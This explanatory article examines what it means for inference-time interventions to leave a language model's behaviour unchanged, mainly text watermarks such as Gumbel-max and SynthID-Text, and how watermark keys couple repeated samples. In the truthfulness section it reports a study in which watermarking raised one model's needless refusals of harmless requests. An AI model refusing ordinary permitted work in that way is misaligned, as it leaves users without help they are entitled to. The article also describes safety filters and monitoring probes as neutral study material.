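# What it should mean for an inference-time intervention to leave model behaviour unchanged

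## Language model sampling and four kinds of intervention

A large language model is a program that continues text. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers that govern its computations. An *inference-time intervention* changes how the trained model runs without changing those weights. Companies use such interventions to watermark a model's text, steer it towards or away from some trait, block dangerous answers and watch for misuse, and they often say that the model's behaviour is unchanged. When Anthropic announced a text watermark for its Claude models in August 2026, it promised no "practical impact on the quality or content" of the outputs (*How Claude’s text watermark works*, 2026). Judging such a promise requires some knowledge of how a model gets from a prompt to a reply.

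### From a prompt to a word

Models handle text as *tokens*: words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems vary between runs, give the standard formula that turns the scores into probabilities:

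$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $T$ is the *temperature*, a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities.

At temperature 1, a model might continue the text "The weather was cold and", a variant of an example in Anthropic's announcement, with "grey" with probability 0.6 or "overcast" with probability 0.4. (These numbers are invented and treat each word as one token. A real model would leave a little probability for thousands of other tokens.) At temperature 0.5, the probabilities become roughly 0.69 and 0.31, and at temperature 2, roughly 0.55 and 0.45. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of "grey" approaches 1. At a temperature of exactly zero, software usually picks the top-scoring token every time, which is called greedy decoding.

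A second common setting, *top-p*, keeps only the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. It sets all other probabilities to zero and rescales the ones it kept. Both words remain possible with $p$ at 0.9, but at 0.5 "grey" reaches the threshold by itself, so "overcast" cannot be sampled. A simpler setting, *top-k*, keeps the $k$ most probable tokens.

The software then picks the next token at random. A pseudorandom number generator, a deterministic algorithm whose output looks random, produces a number $u$ between 0 and 1. If $u$ is below 0.6, the word is "grey"; otherwise it is "overcast". The generator starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed gives the same sequence of draws. Choosing one token from the probabilities is called the *sampling step*. The software appends the new token to the text and repeats the whole process until the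 reply is complete.

### Behaviour as a distribution

One reply says little about how a model behaves, since the next reply to the same prompt may differ. A better object is the *response distribution*: the probability of each possible response to a given prompt. It follows from the token probabilities by multiplication. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$,

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

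If the weather sentence ends after one more word, its response distribution consists of two probabilities, 0.6 and 0.4. But Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $9.5 \times 10^{93}$ sequences of only twenty tokens. A distribution over that many sequences can't be written out in full, so testers can only draw samples from it or reason about it mathematically.

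An *agent* is a model in a loop with tools. In Hydari and Iqbal's description, the model generates text from the current state (the goal, the conversation, any retrieved documents), software parses the text into an action such as a database query, the outside world returns a result, and the result enters the next state. Their running example is a refund dispute, where a few tokens separate a call that looks up the order from a call that escalates the case to a human. So for an agent, behaviour means a distribution over whole sequences of actions and results. From a given starting state, the probability of a run is

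$$P(\text{run}) = \prod_{r} P(Y_r \mid S_r)\; P(O_r \mid A_r, E_r),$$

where, in round $r$, $S_r$ is the agent's state, $Y_r$ the text it generates, $A_r$ the action parsed from that text, $E_r$ the condition of the outside world and $O_r$ the result that comes back. An intervention on the model acts directly on the first factor only. But a different action brings back a different result, and everything after that starts from a different state, which is how a change of one word can end in a different refund decision.

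### Where the four interventions act

*Activation steering* comes earliest, before there are any probabilities. As a model's layers process text, they compute long vectors of numbers, the *activations*, which represent the text so far. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) sets out a common recipe. Researchers take pairs of texts that differ in some trait, compute the difference in activations within each pair, and average the differences to get a direction $v$. While the model runs, a small piece of code known as a forward hook adds that direction to the activations $h$ at a chosen layer:

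$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the shift. The remaining layers work with the shifted vector, so the output probabilities usually change. For example, the probability of "overcast" might rise from 0.4 to 0.7. The size of the change is hard to predict from $\alpha$ alone because, as *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) points out, it also depends on the activations already present and on what the later layers do with them.

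A *watermark* of the kind Anthropic describes replaces the random draw and leaves the activations unchanged. The software computes $u$ from a secret number, the *watermark key*, and the preceding tokens, instead of taking it from an ordinary random number generator. Raschka's *How Claude’s Text Watermarking Works* gives the context as four words. If the computed number is 0.37, the word is "grey". Someone with the key can later repeat the computation and check whether a text fits the key better than expected by chance. Other watermarks act before the draw. A well-known one from Kirchenbauer and colleagues adds a bonus to the scores of a pseudorandomly chosen "green" part of the vocabulary. A bonus of 1 for "overcast" alone would raise its probability from 0.40 to about 0.64. Anthropic uses a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text and counts it among the schemes that change only the source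 of randomness. However, Souverain's *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (2025), which classifies schemes by the stage at which they intervene, describes SynthID-Text as partly a change to the scores.

An *output filter* acts on text that the model has already produced. It is a classifier, a program trained to recognise unwanted content, that blocks, replaces or regenerates some outputs. It can act before a reply is complete. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter at Anthropic that checks tokens in batches as they appear, together with the user's request. In a trial, the final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, compared with 0.38% for the company's earlier version. The response distribution depends heavily on what the filter does after flagging an output. Suppose it flags "overcast". If it replaces the word with a refusal,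 users see "grey" 60% of the time and a refusal 40% of the time. If it regenerates until an output passes, they see "grey" every time.

A *monitoring hook* is code that reads activations during a run without writing to them. In the weather example, the probabilities stay at 0.6 and 0.4, and the hook produces a log entry. Steering and monitoring can both use forward hooks, so knowing that a company has installed hooks isn't enough to tell whether they steer the model or only monitor it. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents a library that runs probes, which are small classifiers on activations, while a model serves live users. Its asynchronous probes get copies of the activations through a queue, and if the queue overflows, the library discards data by default rather than slow the model. Its inline probes sit on the generation path and can abort a request. A probe that can do this is an output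 filter, even though it never reads the text. Cunningham and colleagues use a probe as the first stage of their filter.

### The reference system

To say that an intervention leaves behaviour unchanged is to compare it with the behaviour of a *reference system*, which is the model and its settings without the intervention. The model's name is not enough to identify this system. A usable description includes the weights, the sampler settings, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, which come before the user's text) and any filters already running. For an agent, it also includes the tools and the rules about what stays in the model's context.

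In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning, shipped a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had once sat idle for over an hour, and added a line to the system prompt asking for shorter text. The API, the interface through which developers call the models directly, was unaffected. So the same models behaved as before through the API but differently in Claude Code than they had a few weeks earlier. The line about length had gone through weeks of internal testing without a regression. Engineers saw a 3% drop on one evaluation only when they removed prompt lines one by one and ran a broader set of evaluations.

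Sampler settings matter for a similar reason. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says that on six older models, including Claude Opus 4.6, text may not reliably carry the watermark if the user changes temperature, top-p or top-k. A finding at the default settings therefore may not hold at other settings. Some newer models don't let the user change these parameters. Requests to Claude Haiku 5.5 that set them can return an error, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*. This makes the reference system easier to specify, but it also prevents outsiders from testing the model at other settings.

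The description should include existing filters because interventions accumulate. If a company adds a watermark to a model that already has a filter, a comparison with the model with neither mixes the effects of the two. Comparing each release only with the previous one is also a mistake, because ten changes can each look negligible and still add up to something users notice.

Even a fully specified reference system gives different results from run to run. Much of this variation comes from ordinary sampling. In the weather example, ten draws from the same distribution contain exactly six "greys" only about a quarter of the time. The same prompt can also get slightly different probabilities depending on how many other requests the server processes with it. Servers handle many users' requests together in batches, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*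 (2025) explains that batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round as they go, so a different order gives slightly different final digits.

These tiny shifts can have visible effects. At temperature zero, they can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen, and the rest of the reply then diverges. At ordinary temperatures, if the probability of "grey" moves from 0.6 to 0.6001, the same random number selects a different word about once in ten thousand draws. If every token in a thousand-token reply carried a shift of that size, roughly one reply in ten would differ even with the same seed. Faults in the serving software can have much larger effects. InfoQ (2025), a software news site, reports Anthropic's account of a routing error that affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, on 31 August 2025.

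Agents' scores vary enough between runs to undermine many claims of "no change". *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports on 60,000 agent runs, in which the score from a single pass through a benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which pass was chosen. Even at temperature zero, the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points. One pass with an intervention and one without it therefore cannot show whether a three-point difference is real. A steady average can also hide variation in individual scenarios. In *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, five repeats of an identical configuration gave an average score of 67.28 out of 100 with a standard deviation of only 0.94, yet 16 of the 32 scenarios passed in some of those runs and failed in others.

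Even after we specify the reference system and measure how much it varies, "unchanged" can mean at least seven things, and an intervention may meet one of these criteria but fail another.

| Criterion | The question it answers |
|---|---|
| Per-response equality | Averaged over watermark keys, is each single response exactly as likely as before? |
| Joint equality | If someone asks several times, do the answers vary together as independent draws from the reference system would? |
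| Indistinguishability to an observer | Could a particular observer, with stated access and computing power, tell the two systems apart? |
| Bounded difference | If probabilities do shift, how far can they shift at most? |
| Same output from the same seed | With the same prompt and the same random numbers, does the same text come out? |
| Capability retention | Do scores on tests of ability stay within a stated margin? |
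| Specificity | Does the intervention change the behaviour it targets and no other? |

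## The same distribution for each response

Per-response equality compares a watermarked system with its reference system one reply at a time. A watermark meets the criterion if, for every prompt $x$ and every response $y$,

$$\mathbb{E}_k\big[P_k(y \mid x)\big] = P(y \mid x).$$

Here $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the reference system produces $y$, and $P_k(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the watermarked system produces it with key $k$. $\mathbb{E}_k$ is the average over all the keys the company might have drawn at random. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (Verma, Phan and Trivedi, 2025) uses this condition as its definition of "distortion-free". Other papers call the same property "unbiased" or "single-sequence non-distortionary".

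Per-response equality only requires $P_k$ to match $P$ on average over keys, so $P_k$ for one fixed key can be very different from $P$. After "The weather was cold and", one key might give "grey" every time and another might give "overcast" every time, as long as 60% of keys give "grey".

A useful consequence follows. Let $f(y)$ be any score for a single response, such as a grade for accuracy or one reader's pleasure in the prose. Then

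$$\mathbb{E}_k\Big[\sum_y P_k(y \mid x)\, f(y)\Big] = \sum_y P(y \mid x)\, f(y),$$

so the expected score is the same with and without the watermark. Nobody needs to know what $f$ is or how to measure it.

### The Gumbel-max rule

Scott Aaronson, in *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking*, dates the first scheme of this kind to autumn 2022, when Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, was working at OpenAI. Ordinary sampling can settle each word with a single random number. The Gumbel-max rule needs one for every token in the vocabulary. The software computes these numbers, $u_i$, from the watermark key and the preceding tokens, and then picks the token with the largest value of

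$$u_i^{1/p_i}.$$

Suppose the key assigns 0.50 to "grey" and 0.70 to "overcast", and their probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. Then "grey" scores $0.50^{1/0.6} \approx 0.315$ and "overcast" scores $0.70^{1/0.4} \approx 0.410$, so the software writes "overcast". Less probable words get higher exponents, which lower their scores because raising a number between 0 and 1 to a higher power shrinks it.

The handicap is exactly the right size. Fix the number for "grey" at $s$. Then "grey" wins if $u_{\text{overcast}}^{1/0.4} < s^{1/0.6}$, which is the same as $u_{\text{overcast}} < s^{2/3}$. Over random keys, $u_{\text{overcast}}$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so this happens with probability $s^{2/3}$. Averaging over $s$ gives

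$$P(\text{grey wins}) = \int_0^1 s^{2/3}\, ds = \frac{1}{1 + 2/3} = 0.6.$$

With a full vocabulary, the exponents for all of token $i$'s rivals add up to $(1-p_i)/p_i$, and the integral comes out at $p_i$.

The watermark lies in the relation between the text and the secret numbers. Winning tokens tend to have high numbers, with an average of $1/(1+p_i)$, which is 0.625 when "grey" wins and 0.714 when "overcast" does. Over many keys, the chosen word's number averages about 0.66, compared with 0.5 for text written without the key. One word is too little to detect the watermark, but over several hundred words the difference becomes clear to anyone who can recompute the numbers. A token with probability 1 has an average of exactly 0.5, so it provides no evidence of the watermark.

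### SynthID-Text's tournament

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text gets to the same place by a different route. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe a knockout tournament that the software holds for every token:

1. The software hashes the watermark key together with the last four tokens to get a seed.
2. From that seed, $m$ pseudorandom functions each assign a 0 or a 1 to every token in the vocabulary.
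3. The software draws $2^m$ candidates from the model's own probabilities in the ordinary way. The same word can enter many times.
4. It pairs the candidates at random. In each pair the word with the higher value under the first function goes through, and a coin flip settles ties.
5. The winners meet in new pairs under the second function, then the third, until one is left. That word is the next token.

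The experiments mostly used 30 rounds. Running these directly would require drawing over a billion candidates per token, so Dathathri and colleagues also provide a vectorised calculation that avoids this.

A single round shows why this can preserve the probabilities. Two candidates are both "grey" 36% of the time and both "overcast" 16% of the time. The other 48% of the time there is one of each, and each word wins half of those matches over random seeds because the functions treat all words alike. So "grey" wins with probability 0.36 + 0.24 = 0.6. The same argument applies to whatever probabilities enter the next round, so it holds for all 30 rounds.

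If a seed gives "grey" a 1 and "overcast" a 0, a single round raises the probability of "grey" from 0.6 to 0.84. If the values are reversed, the probability drops to 0.36, and if they tie, it stays at 0.6. This resolves the disagreement over whether SynthID-Text changes the model's scores or only the source of randomness. An individual seed can change the probabilities, but the changes cancel out on average over random seeds.

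They cancel only if each match has two competitors. With three, the possible values for "grey" are 0.936, 0.216 and 0.6, and the average is 0.588. Dathathri and colleagues call this the distortionary configuration and offer it for uses where strong detection is worth some loss of quality. So knowing that a system uses SynthID-Text is not enough to determine whether it meets per-response equality.

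### Why green lists fail the test

A green-list watermark also changes the probabilities, but the changes don't average out over keys. Suppose a random key makes each word green with probability one half, and green words get a bonus of 1 on their scores. If "grey" and "overcast" have the same colour, their probabilities stay the same. The probability of "grey" rises from 0.6 to about 0.80 if only "grey" is green, and falls to about 0.36 if only "overcast" is. Its average over keys is 0.59, and a bonus of 2 lowers that average to 0.57.

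The shift is small in this example, but it recurs at every uncertain word, always towards the less probable option. The detector counts green tokens. In a text of 200 tokens with a quarter of the vocabulary green, the expected number by chance is 50, with a standard deviation of about 6, so a count of 80 would be strong evidence of a watermark.

### Contexts that repeat within a response

The proofs above cover one token. Extending them to a whole response requires fresh random numbers at each step, but the seed depends only on the key and the last four tokens. Suppose a diary entry contains the phrase "the weather was cold and" twice. The Gumbel-max software computes the same numbers both times, so if the probabilities are also the same, it picks the same word. If those probabilities are 0.6 for "grey" and 0.4 for "overcast", the entry has "grey" twice 60% of the time and "overcast" twice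 40% of the time, whereas the reference system would produce one of each 48% of the time.

Each word, taken alone, still has the right probability. Dathathri and colleagues call this weaker property single-token non-distortion. But the response as a whole has the wrong distribution, and the error can grow as the text continues, because a repeated phrase makes a repeated continuation more likely and the text can get stuck in a loop.

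The remedy is repeated context masking. The software keeps a list of the four-token windows it has already used in the current response. When a window comes up again, the software draws the next token with ordinary randomness. Every watermarked token then has its own seed, so the tokens' average probabilities multiply to give the reference probability of the full response. Masked tokens carry no watermark, so detection gets a little weaker. The equality is exact only for truly random numbers. Real systems compute theirs with a hash function, which should make any remaining difference infeasible to find. In most of their experiments, Dathathri and colleagues clear the list after each response, because per-response equality does not restrict how one response relates to the next.

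### The dispute over Claude's watermark

The EU's AI Act requires providers to make generated text identifiable by machine. *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (European Commission, 2026) presents the code as a voluntary guide to the Act's transparency duties, which took effect on 2 August 2026. Anthropic signed the code in July and explained its watermark on 14 August. It applies the watermark worldwide because, it says, it has no durable way to limit it by region.

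Anthropic claims that only the source of randomness changes, and that it rarely matters to readers whether the weather is described as "grey" or "overcast". It also says that its internal tests found no effect on content, creativity or readability.

John Gruber replied the next day on his technology blog, Daring Fireball, in *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing*. He argued that no two synonyms mean quite the same thing, so a model should choose the best word every time. A watermark must sometimes make the best word less likely, so by Gruber's reasoning it must make the text worse, if only slightly. He also objected on principle to letting anything but the user's needs influence the words.

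Aaronson replied bluntly that Gruber had misunderstood how language models sample. The software draws each response from a probability distribution, so there was never an original document for the watermark to spoil. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, was more sympathetic to the intuition. He conceded that if a model's output were deterministic, a watermark would have to make it at least marginally worse. But the output is already random, which leaves enough room to encode a mark without changing the distribution.

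The confusion arises partly because Gruber's essay describes a green-list scheme, as a commenter on Aaronson's post noticed. The complaint has some force against that kind of watermark, which does make "overcast" more common. The description of SynthID that Gruber quotes added to the confusion, because Google wrote that the system "adjusts these probability scores" without mentioning that the tilts cancel.

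Gruber (2026), in *Follow-Up Thoughts on Watermarking Schemes for AI-Generated Text*, argued that temperature adds randomness to improve the prose, while a watermark adds it for an unrelated purpose and so probably lowers its quality somewhat. Gruber thought a harmless watermark was possible but highly unlikely, and wanted to see examples.

Per-response equality answers this objection. Sampling improves prose because of the probabilities it draws from, and these stay the same on average wherever the random numbers come from. Ordinary servers already use pseudorandom numbers, which have no literary purpose either. The integral for "grey" shows that the two distributions are equal, which comparing two sample texts can't do. The result holds for any score $f$, including one based on Gruber's own taste in prose.

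It also makes some of the defenders' arguments unnecessary. Aaronson writes that the possible outputs are "all of them about equally good", and Anthropic relies on the claim that the choice of word seldom matters. Gruber has good reason to dispute that, but the watermark doesn't depend on the claim being true. If "overcast" is a much worse word, the reference system already writes it 40% of the time, and the watermarked system writes it no more often.

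Gruber makes a similar complaint about code. Anthropic says that the watermark barely affects code because code often has to be exact, and Gruber takes this as an admission that the company values precision in code but not in prose. But the watermark works the same way in both, and can hardly affect the choice of token wherever one token is nearly certain, such as the "4" after "2 + 2 =" or the "Mathematica" after "Principia". Aaronson expects most code to have plenty of room for a watermark, in variable names, spacing and the order of terms.

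Even if the watermark doesn't reduce quality by "one iota", Gruber objects to companies applying it behind users' backs when only the company can check for it. Anthropic currently offers detection as a private preview to some business customers and to eligible organisations, including regulators, news media, fact-checkers and researchers. Mowshowitz replies that every AI product already reflects thousands of decisions that its makers made for reasons other than the customer's wishes. That is a fair reply to the demand that only the user's needs should count, but it doesn't address who can check for the watermark. Keeping the distribution the same doesn't settle that question either, and it doesn't help with the problems Mowshowitz concedes, such as cheats who strip the watermark and then cite a clean result as proof of innocence, or people who come under suspicion because Claude proofread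 their work.

The evidence on Claude is also incomplete, because Anthropic's announcement gives neither the number of competitors in each match nor the rule for repeated contexts. The claim about the source of randomness implies the two-competitor form, but outsiders have to take that on trust until Anthropic publishes the more detailed technical guidance it promises.

OpenAI followed on 5 October 2026 with *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, which calls text watermarking and detection early technologies with significant limitations and sets out a phased approach. According to Sharma (2026), in *ChatGPT users, your AI-written text will soon carry a hidden watermark*, the company's method, textGrain, adds a statistical signal to the model's choice of words. OpenAI planned to start with ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in the EU, to let API customers elsewhere opt in, and to give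 approved researchers and expert organisations access to the detector first. The phrase "a statistical signal" could describe either a green list or a tournament, so it doesn't establish whether textGrain meets per-response equality.

### The live test on Gemini

Both Anthropic and Mowshowitz cite an experiment by Dathathri and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They sent a random fraction of queries on Gemini, Google's chatbot, to a model with the two-competitor watermark, and an equal number to the same model without it. They compared users' ratings across about 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher with the watermark and the thumbs-down rate was 0.02% lower. They report that both differences were statistically insignificant and well within the 95% confidence intervals, but they do not report how wide those intervals were.

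The missing interval widths matter because few users rate responses. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates are shares of the ratings received, not of the 20 million responses. Suppose that 1% of responses were rated and 70% of the ratings were positive (both figures are invented). Each version would then have about 100,000 ratings, and the 95% interval for the difference in thumbs-up rates would be about ±0.4 percentage points, which is about forty times the reported difference. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down differences are also nearly a single measurement, because the two rates must add up to 100%.

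Gruber dismissed the experiment because nobody gives a thumbs-down for "bananas" where "pineapple" would have been better. That is a reasonable criticism of using thumbs ratings to measure style, but the experiment is better suited to catching software faults, such as loops or garbled text, which the mathematics can't rule out and users would notice.

In a smaller but more direct test of quality, raters compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers from Gemma 7B-IT, a small open model from Google, to 3,000 questions that called for explanations of several sentences. They judged grammar and coherence, relevance, correctness, helpfulness and overall quality, and Dathathri and colleagues found no significant difference on any of the five. Even with no ties, 3,000 comparisons leave an uncertainty of about 1.8 percentage points either way in the share of raters who prefer one version, so a slight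 preference could have gone undetected.

### A hard case: lower truthfulness under Gumbel-max

Verma and colleagues report results that seem to contradict the theory. They ran four small chat models without a watermark, with a Gumbel-max watermark and with a green-list watermark. GPT-4o-mini graded their answers from 0 to 5 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. All four scored lower with Gumbel-max than without a watermark, and lower still with the green list. Among three larger models, one became substantially less truthful under watermarking and two stayed near their baselines.

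Refusals also changed, but the direction depended on the model. On 680 harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, Phi-3-Mini's rate of needless refusals rose by 43.5% under Gumbel-max. Qwen2-7B's rate fell by 9.1%, while its unsafe answers to harmful requests increased by 3.9%.

Verma and colleagues accept that Gumbel-max preserves the distribution of each response. They attribute the lower truthfulness grades to its constraining the randomness of sampling, which alters each generation's path. This explanation is incomplete, because a truthfulness grade is a score $f$ for a single response, and per-response equality fixes its average over keys. A different path can change which answer appears in a given run, but it can't lower that average. Either the experiment averaged over too few keys, or its sampler did not meet the criterion.

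Temperature is unlikely to explain the losses. The main comparisons all used a temperature of 1.0, with no further adjustment of the scores. The losses were appreciable only at temperatures above 0.6, but almost any disturbance of the sampling would produce that pattern, because there is less randomness to disturb at low temperatures.

The sampler is more suspect, because the paper contains two versions of Gumbel-max. Verma and colleagues wanted to generate several candidate answers and keep the best, but the standard rule always gives the same answer for a fixed prompt and key. So they built a modified version that turns the tokens' scores back into probabilities and makes a second random draw. They show that this version is not distortion-free. A token with probability 0.9 ends up at about 0.816, and in the weather example "grey" would fall from 0.6 to about 0.57. Both changes are close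 to the effect of raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5, which could easily make answers less truthful. Verma and colleagues attribute the single-response losses to the standard rule, but if the modified sampler produced any of those answers, losses in them would be unsurprising.

Repeated contexts might also explain the consistent drop in truthfulness among the four small models. Verma and colleagues don't mention masking repeated contexts. Without masking, even the standard rule meets only the single-token property, and the resulting loops would tend to lower scores for every model.

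The opposite shifts in refusals look more like the effect of a single key. Verma and colleagues don't report how many keys they used. In a chat system, the last tokens before the model's reply mark the start of its turn, so they are usually the same for every prompt. If the hash covers only those tokens, one key produces the same secret numbers for the first word of all 680 replies. Suppose a model is equally likely to open each reply with "I", leading to a refusal, or with "To", leading to help. The reference system would refuse about 340 requests, give or take 13. With one key, the model would refuse either all 680 or none, although the average over keys would still be 340. Real probabilities differ from prompt to prompt, which would make the shift smaller, but it could still be large in either direction.

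To distinguish these explanations, researchers could repeat the benchmark with a few hundred random keys, the standard rule and masked contexts. If the average gap disappeared but scores still varied widely between keys, the watermark would meet per-response equality, and the problem would be using one key for the whole benchmark.

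## Independence between responses

Anthropic explains why a watermark does no harm by comparing it to a game of Monopoly in which the players read their moves from the digits of pi, starting at a randomly chosen digit, instead of rolling a die. The comparison works for one game. But if every game started at the same digit, every table would get the same rolls in the same order, and a spectator would learn no more from a thousand games than from one.

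Per-response equality is about the single game, and *joint equality* is about all the games together. A watermarked system meets joint equality if, for every prompt $x$ and any number of responses $K$,

$$\mathbb{E}_k\big[P_k(y^{(1)}, \dots, y^{(K)} \mid x)\big] = \prod_{i=1}^{K} P(y^{(i)} \mid x).$$

The left side is the probability of getting exactly these $K$ responses, averaged over keys, and the right side is the probability of getting them in $K$ independent draws from the reference system. With $K = 1$, the condition is per-response equality. *SOLO* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this property "K-sample distortion-freeness".

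Suppose two people ask a model to continue "The weather was cold and", and the software uses the Gumbel-max rule with one fixed key. Over random keys, the possible outcomes have these probabilities:

| | Both get "grey" | One of each | Both get "overcast" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference system | 36% | 48% | 16% |
| One fixed key | 60% | 0% | 40% |

Each person gets "grey" with probability 0.6 in both rows, so the watermark meets per-response equality. It fails joint equality because the two people can never get different words. If the company uses one key for everybody, even a million people would all read "grey" or all read "overcast", provided the last four tokens and the model's probabilities are the same. Masking repeated contexts doesn't prevent this, because the software clears its list of used contexts after each response.

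SynthID-Text's tournament leaves a little ordinary randomness in the choice, because the software draws the candidates at random. Let $p$ be the probability of "grey" under a particular key, and let $h = p(1-p)$, which is half the chance that two responses differ. One round of the tournament changes $h$, on average over seeds, to $h - h^2/2$. If $h$ starts at 0.24, its average after thirty rounds is at most 0.052, so two responses agree at least 89% of the time, compared with 52% in the reference system. Anthropic, which uses a version of this method, doesn't discuss repeated sampling in its announcement.

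### Why a watermark cannot survive a repeated context

*Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three levels of the property. A "step-wise" distortion-free watermark preserves the average probabilities of a single token. A "weakly" distortion-free one preserves those of a single response (per-response equality). A "strongly" distortion-free one preserves those of any number of responses taken together (joint equality).

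They prove that no watermark can reach the strong level under *key collisions*. In the schemes discussed here, a key collision happens when the software uses the same watermark key with the same context more than once. The weather example shows why. Let $q_k$ be the probability of "grey" in this context under key $k$. The step-wise property requires $q_k$ to average 0.6 over keys. If two responses collide, both produce "grey" with probability $q_k^2$, and joint equality requires this to average $0.6^2 = 0.36$. The average of a square equals the square of the average only if the quantity never varies, so $q_k$ must be 0.6 for every key. The same holds for every other token, so no key changes any probability and the watermark can't be detected.

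Wu and colleagues also argue that collisions are inevitable because the supply of contexts is finite. More keys would enlarge the supply, but a detector has to try every key, and each one adds a chance of a false positive. If each key has a false positive rate of 1%, the overall rate is 9.6% with ten independent keys and 63% with a hundred.

Collisions are common because responses to the same prompt keep using the same phrases. The counting argument is a weak explanation, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $6 \times 10^{18}$ four-token contexts, more than any company is likely to exhaust soon.

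The impossibility proof also assumes that collisions occur within the set of responses, meaning that the software uses the same key and context more than once. Without collisions, the proof doesn't apply, and Wu and colleagues note that a better way of choosing keys could make the strong level achievable. All the remedies that fully restore joint equality work by avoiding collisions.

### Template funnels

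Guo and colleagues show that collisions between responses are the norm wherever responses follow a template, although designers of watermarks have usually assumed they are rare. They tested the watermark in vLLM, a widely used open-source engine for serving language models. This watermark applies the Gumbel-max rule with the last four tokens of the response as the context. Once a watermark is configured, vLLM applies it to requests by default, according to its documentation.

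Suppose an application asks for ten responses to one question:

1. At the first token, no response has any preceding text of its own. All ten therefore have the same empty context and get the same random numbers, so they start with the same word.
2. The same word gives them the same context at the next token. They stay identical until a four-token window recurs within a response. There the software switches to ordinary randomness, and the responses can diverge.
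3. After that, they reason in different words and have different contexts.
4. Eventually, each response reaches some fixed wording, such as "The answer is" or the name of a field in a JSON record, a standard data format. The model is nearly certain to write these tokens whatever came before.
5. If the fixed wording is at least four tokens long, it fills the whole context. All ten responses then use the same random numbers to choose the answer.

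Guo and colleagues call the fixed wording a *template funnel*. Short answers end by the second step, so they are identical throughout.

A simulation isolates the fifth step. Each response began with twelve random tokens, continued with a fixed template and ended with a choice among three answers with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Guo and colleagues measured excess agreement on a scale where 0% means responses agree as often as independent ones and 100% means they always agree. With a four-token context, excess agreement was about 1% for a three-token template and 100% for a four-token template.

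In real responses, different reasoning can lead to different probabilities for the final answer. The coupling weakens only gradually as these probabilities diverge. If the total variation distance between the two distributions is $d$ (the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event), the two choices coincide with probability at least $(1-d)/(1+d)$. For example, if there are two possible answers and the probability of the first is 0.6 after one line of reasoning and 0.7 after another, the choices agree at least about 82% of the time, compared with 54% if they were independent.

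In the main experiment on vLLM, Guo and colleagues drew ten responses per question at temperature 1 from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. They used 600 general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA and 600 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, each with three different keys. They recorded how often all ten responses were identical, and how well the vote share, the fraction of responses that gave the most common answer, predicted whether that answer was correct. They measured this as the chance that a question whose most common answer is correct has a higher vote share than one whose most common answer is incorrect. Ties count as half, so 50% is no better than guessing.

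| Task and format | Ten identical responses, without and with the watermark | Vote share as a predictor, without and with the watermark |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, short answer | 36%, 99.9% | 83%, 50% |
| TriviaQA, reasoning first | 2%, 88% | 87%, 52% |
| TriviaQA, JSON | 0%, 99% | 85%, 50% |
| GSM8K, plain | 0%, 8% | 89%, 82% |
| GSM8K, JSON | 0%, 23% | 91%, 76% |

The effect is smaller on the mathematics problems because their solutions are longer and the reasoning has usually determined the answer before the template appears. With the watermark, a second model, Ministral-3-8B, returned ten identical short answers for 99.6% of the TriviaQA questions, compared with 5% without it.

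Many applications improve accuracy by sampling repeatedly and taking a majority vote. Across five models, on the two longer TriviaQA formats, a majority vote of ten responses was 5.5 percentage points more accurate than a single response when there was no watermark. With a fixed key, majority-vote accuracy was 6.1 points lower than without the watermark. Per-response equality preserves the average accuracy of single responses, so the watermark removed the benefit of voting. The remaining 0.6 points of the drop are probably noise, given that there were only three keys.

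Changing the prompt or the start of the response does not fully solve the problem. vLLM has a stricter mode that also skips contexts found in the prompt. It fully restored the short answers, but in JSON format 91% of requests still returned ten identical responses. Adding a random string to each prompt reduced this to 42%, but the vote share still predicted correctness less well than it should. Neither change affects the template just before the answer. Longer contexts make collisions rarer, but a longer template can still fill the whole context.

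### What ten responses are worth

The loss of information has a simple formula. Let $\rho$ be the probability that two responses reach the answer with the same context, and $\kappa$ the probability that they then use the same random numbers. (The context must also be new within each response, or masking would apply.) If an answer has probability $\pi$, Guo and colleagues show that the variance of its vote share among $K$ responses is

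$$\frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{K}\,\big[1 + (K-1)\rho\kappa\big].$$

The part before the bracket is the variance for independent responses, and the bracket is the factor by which coupling inflates it. The formula assumes that all responses have the same probabilities at the answer, which fits short answers better than long arguments.
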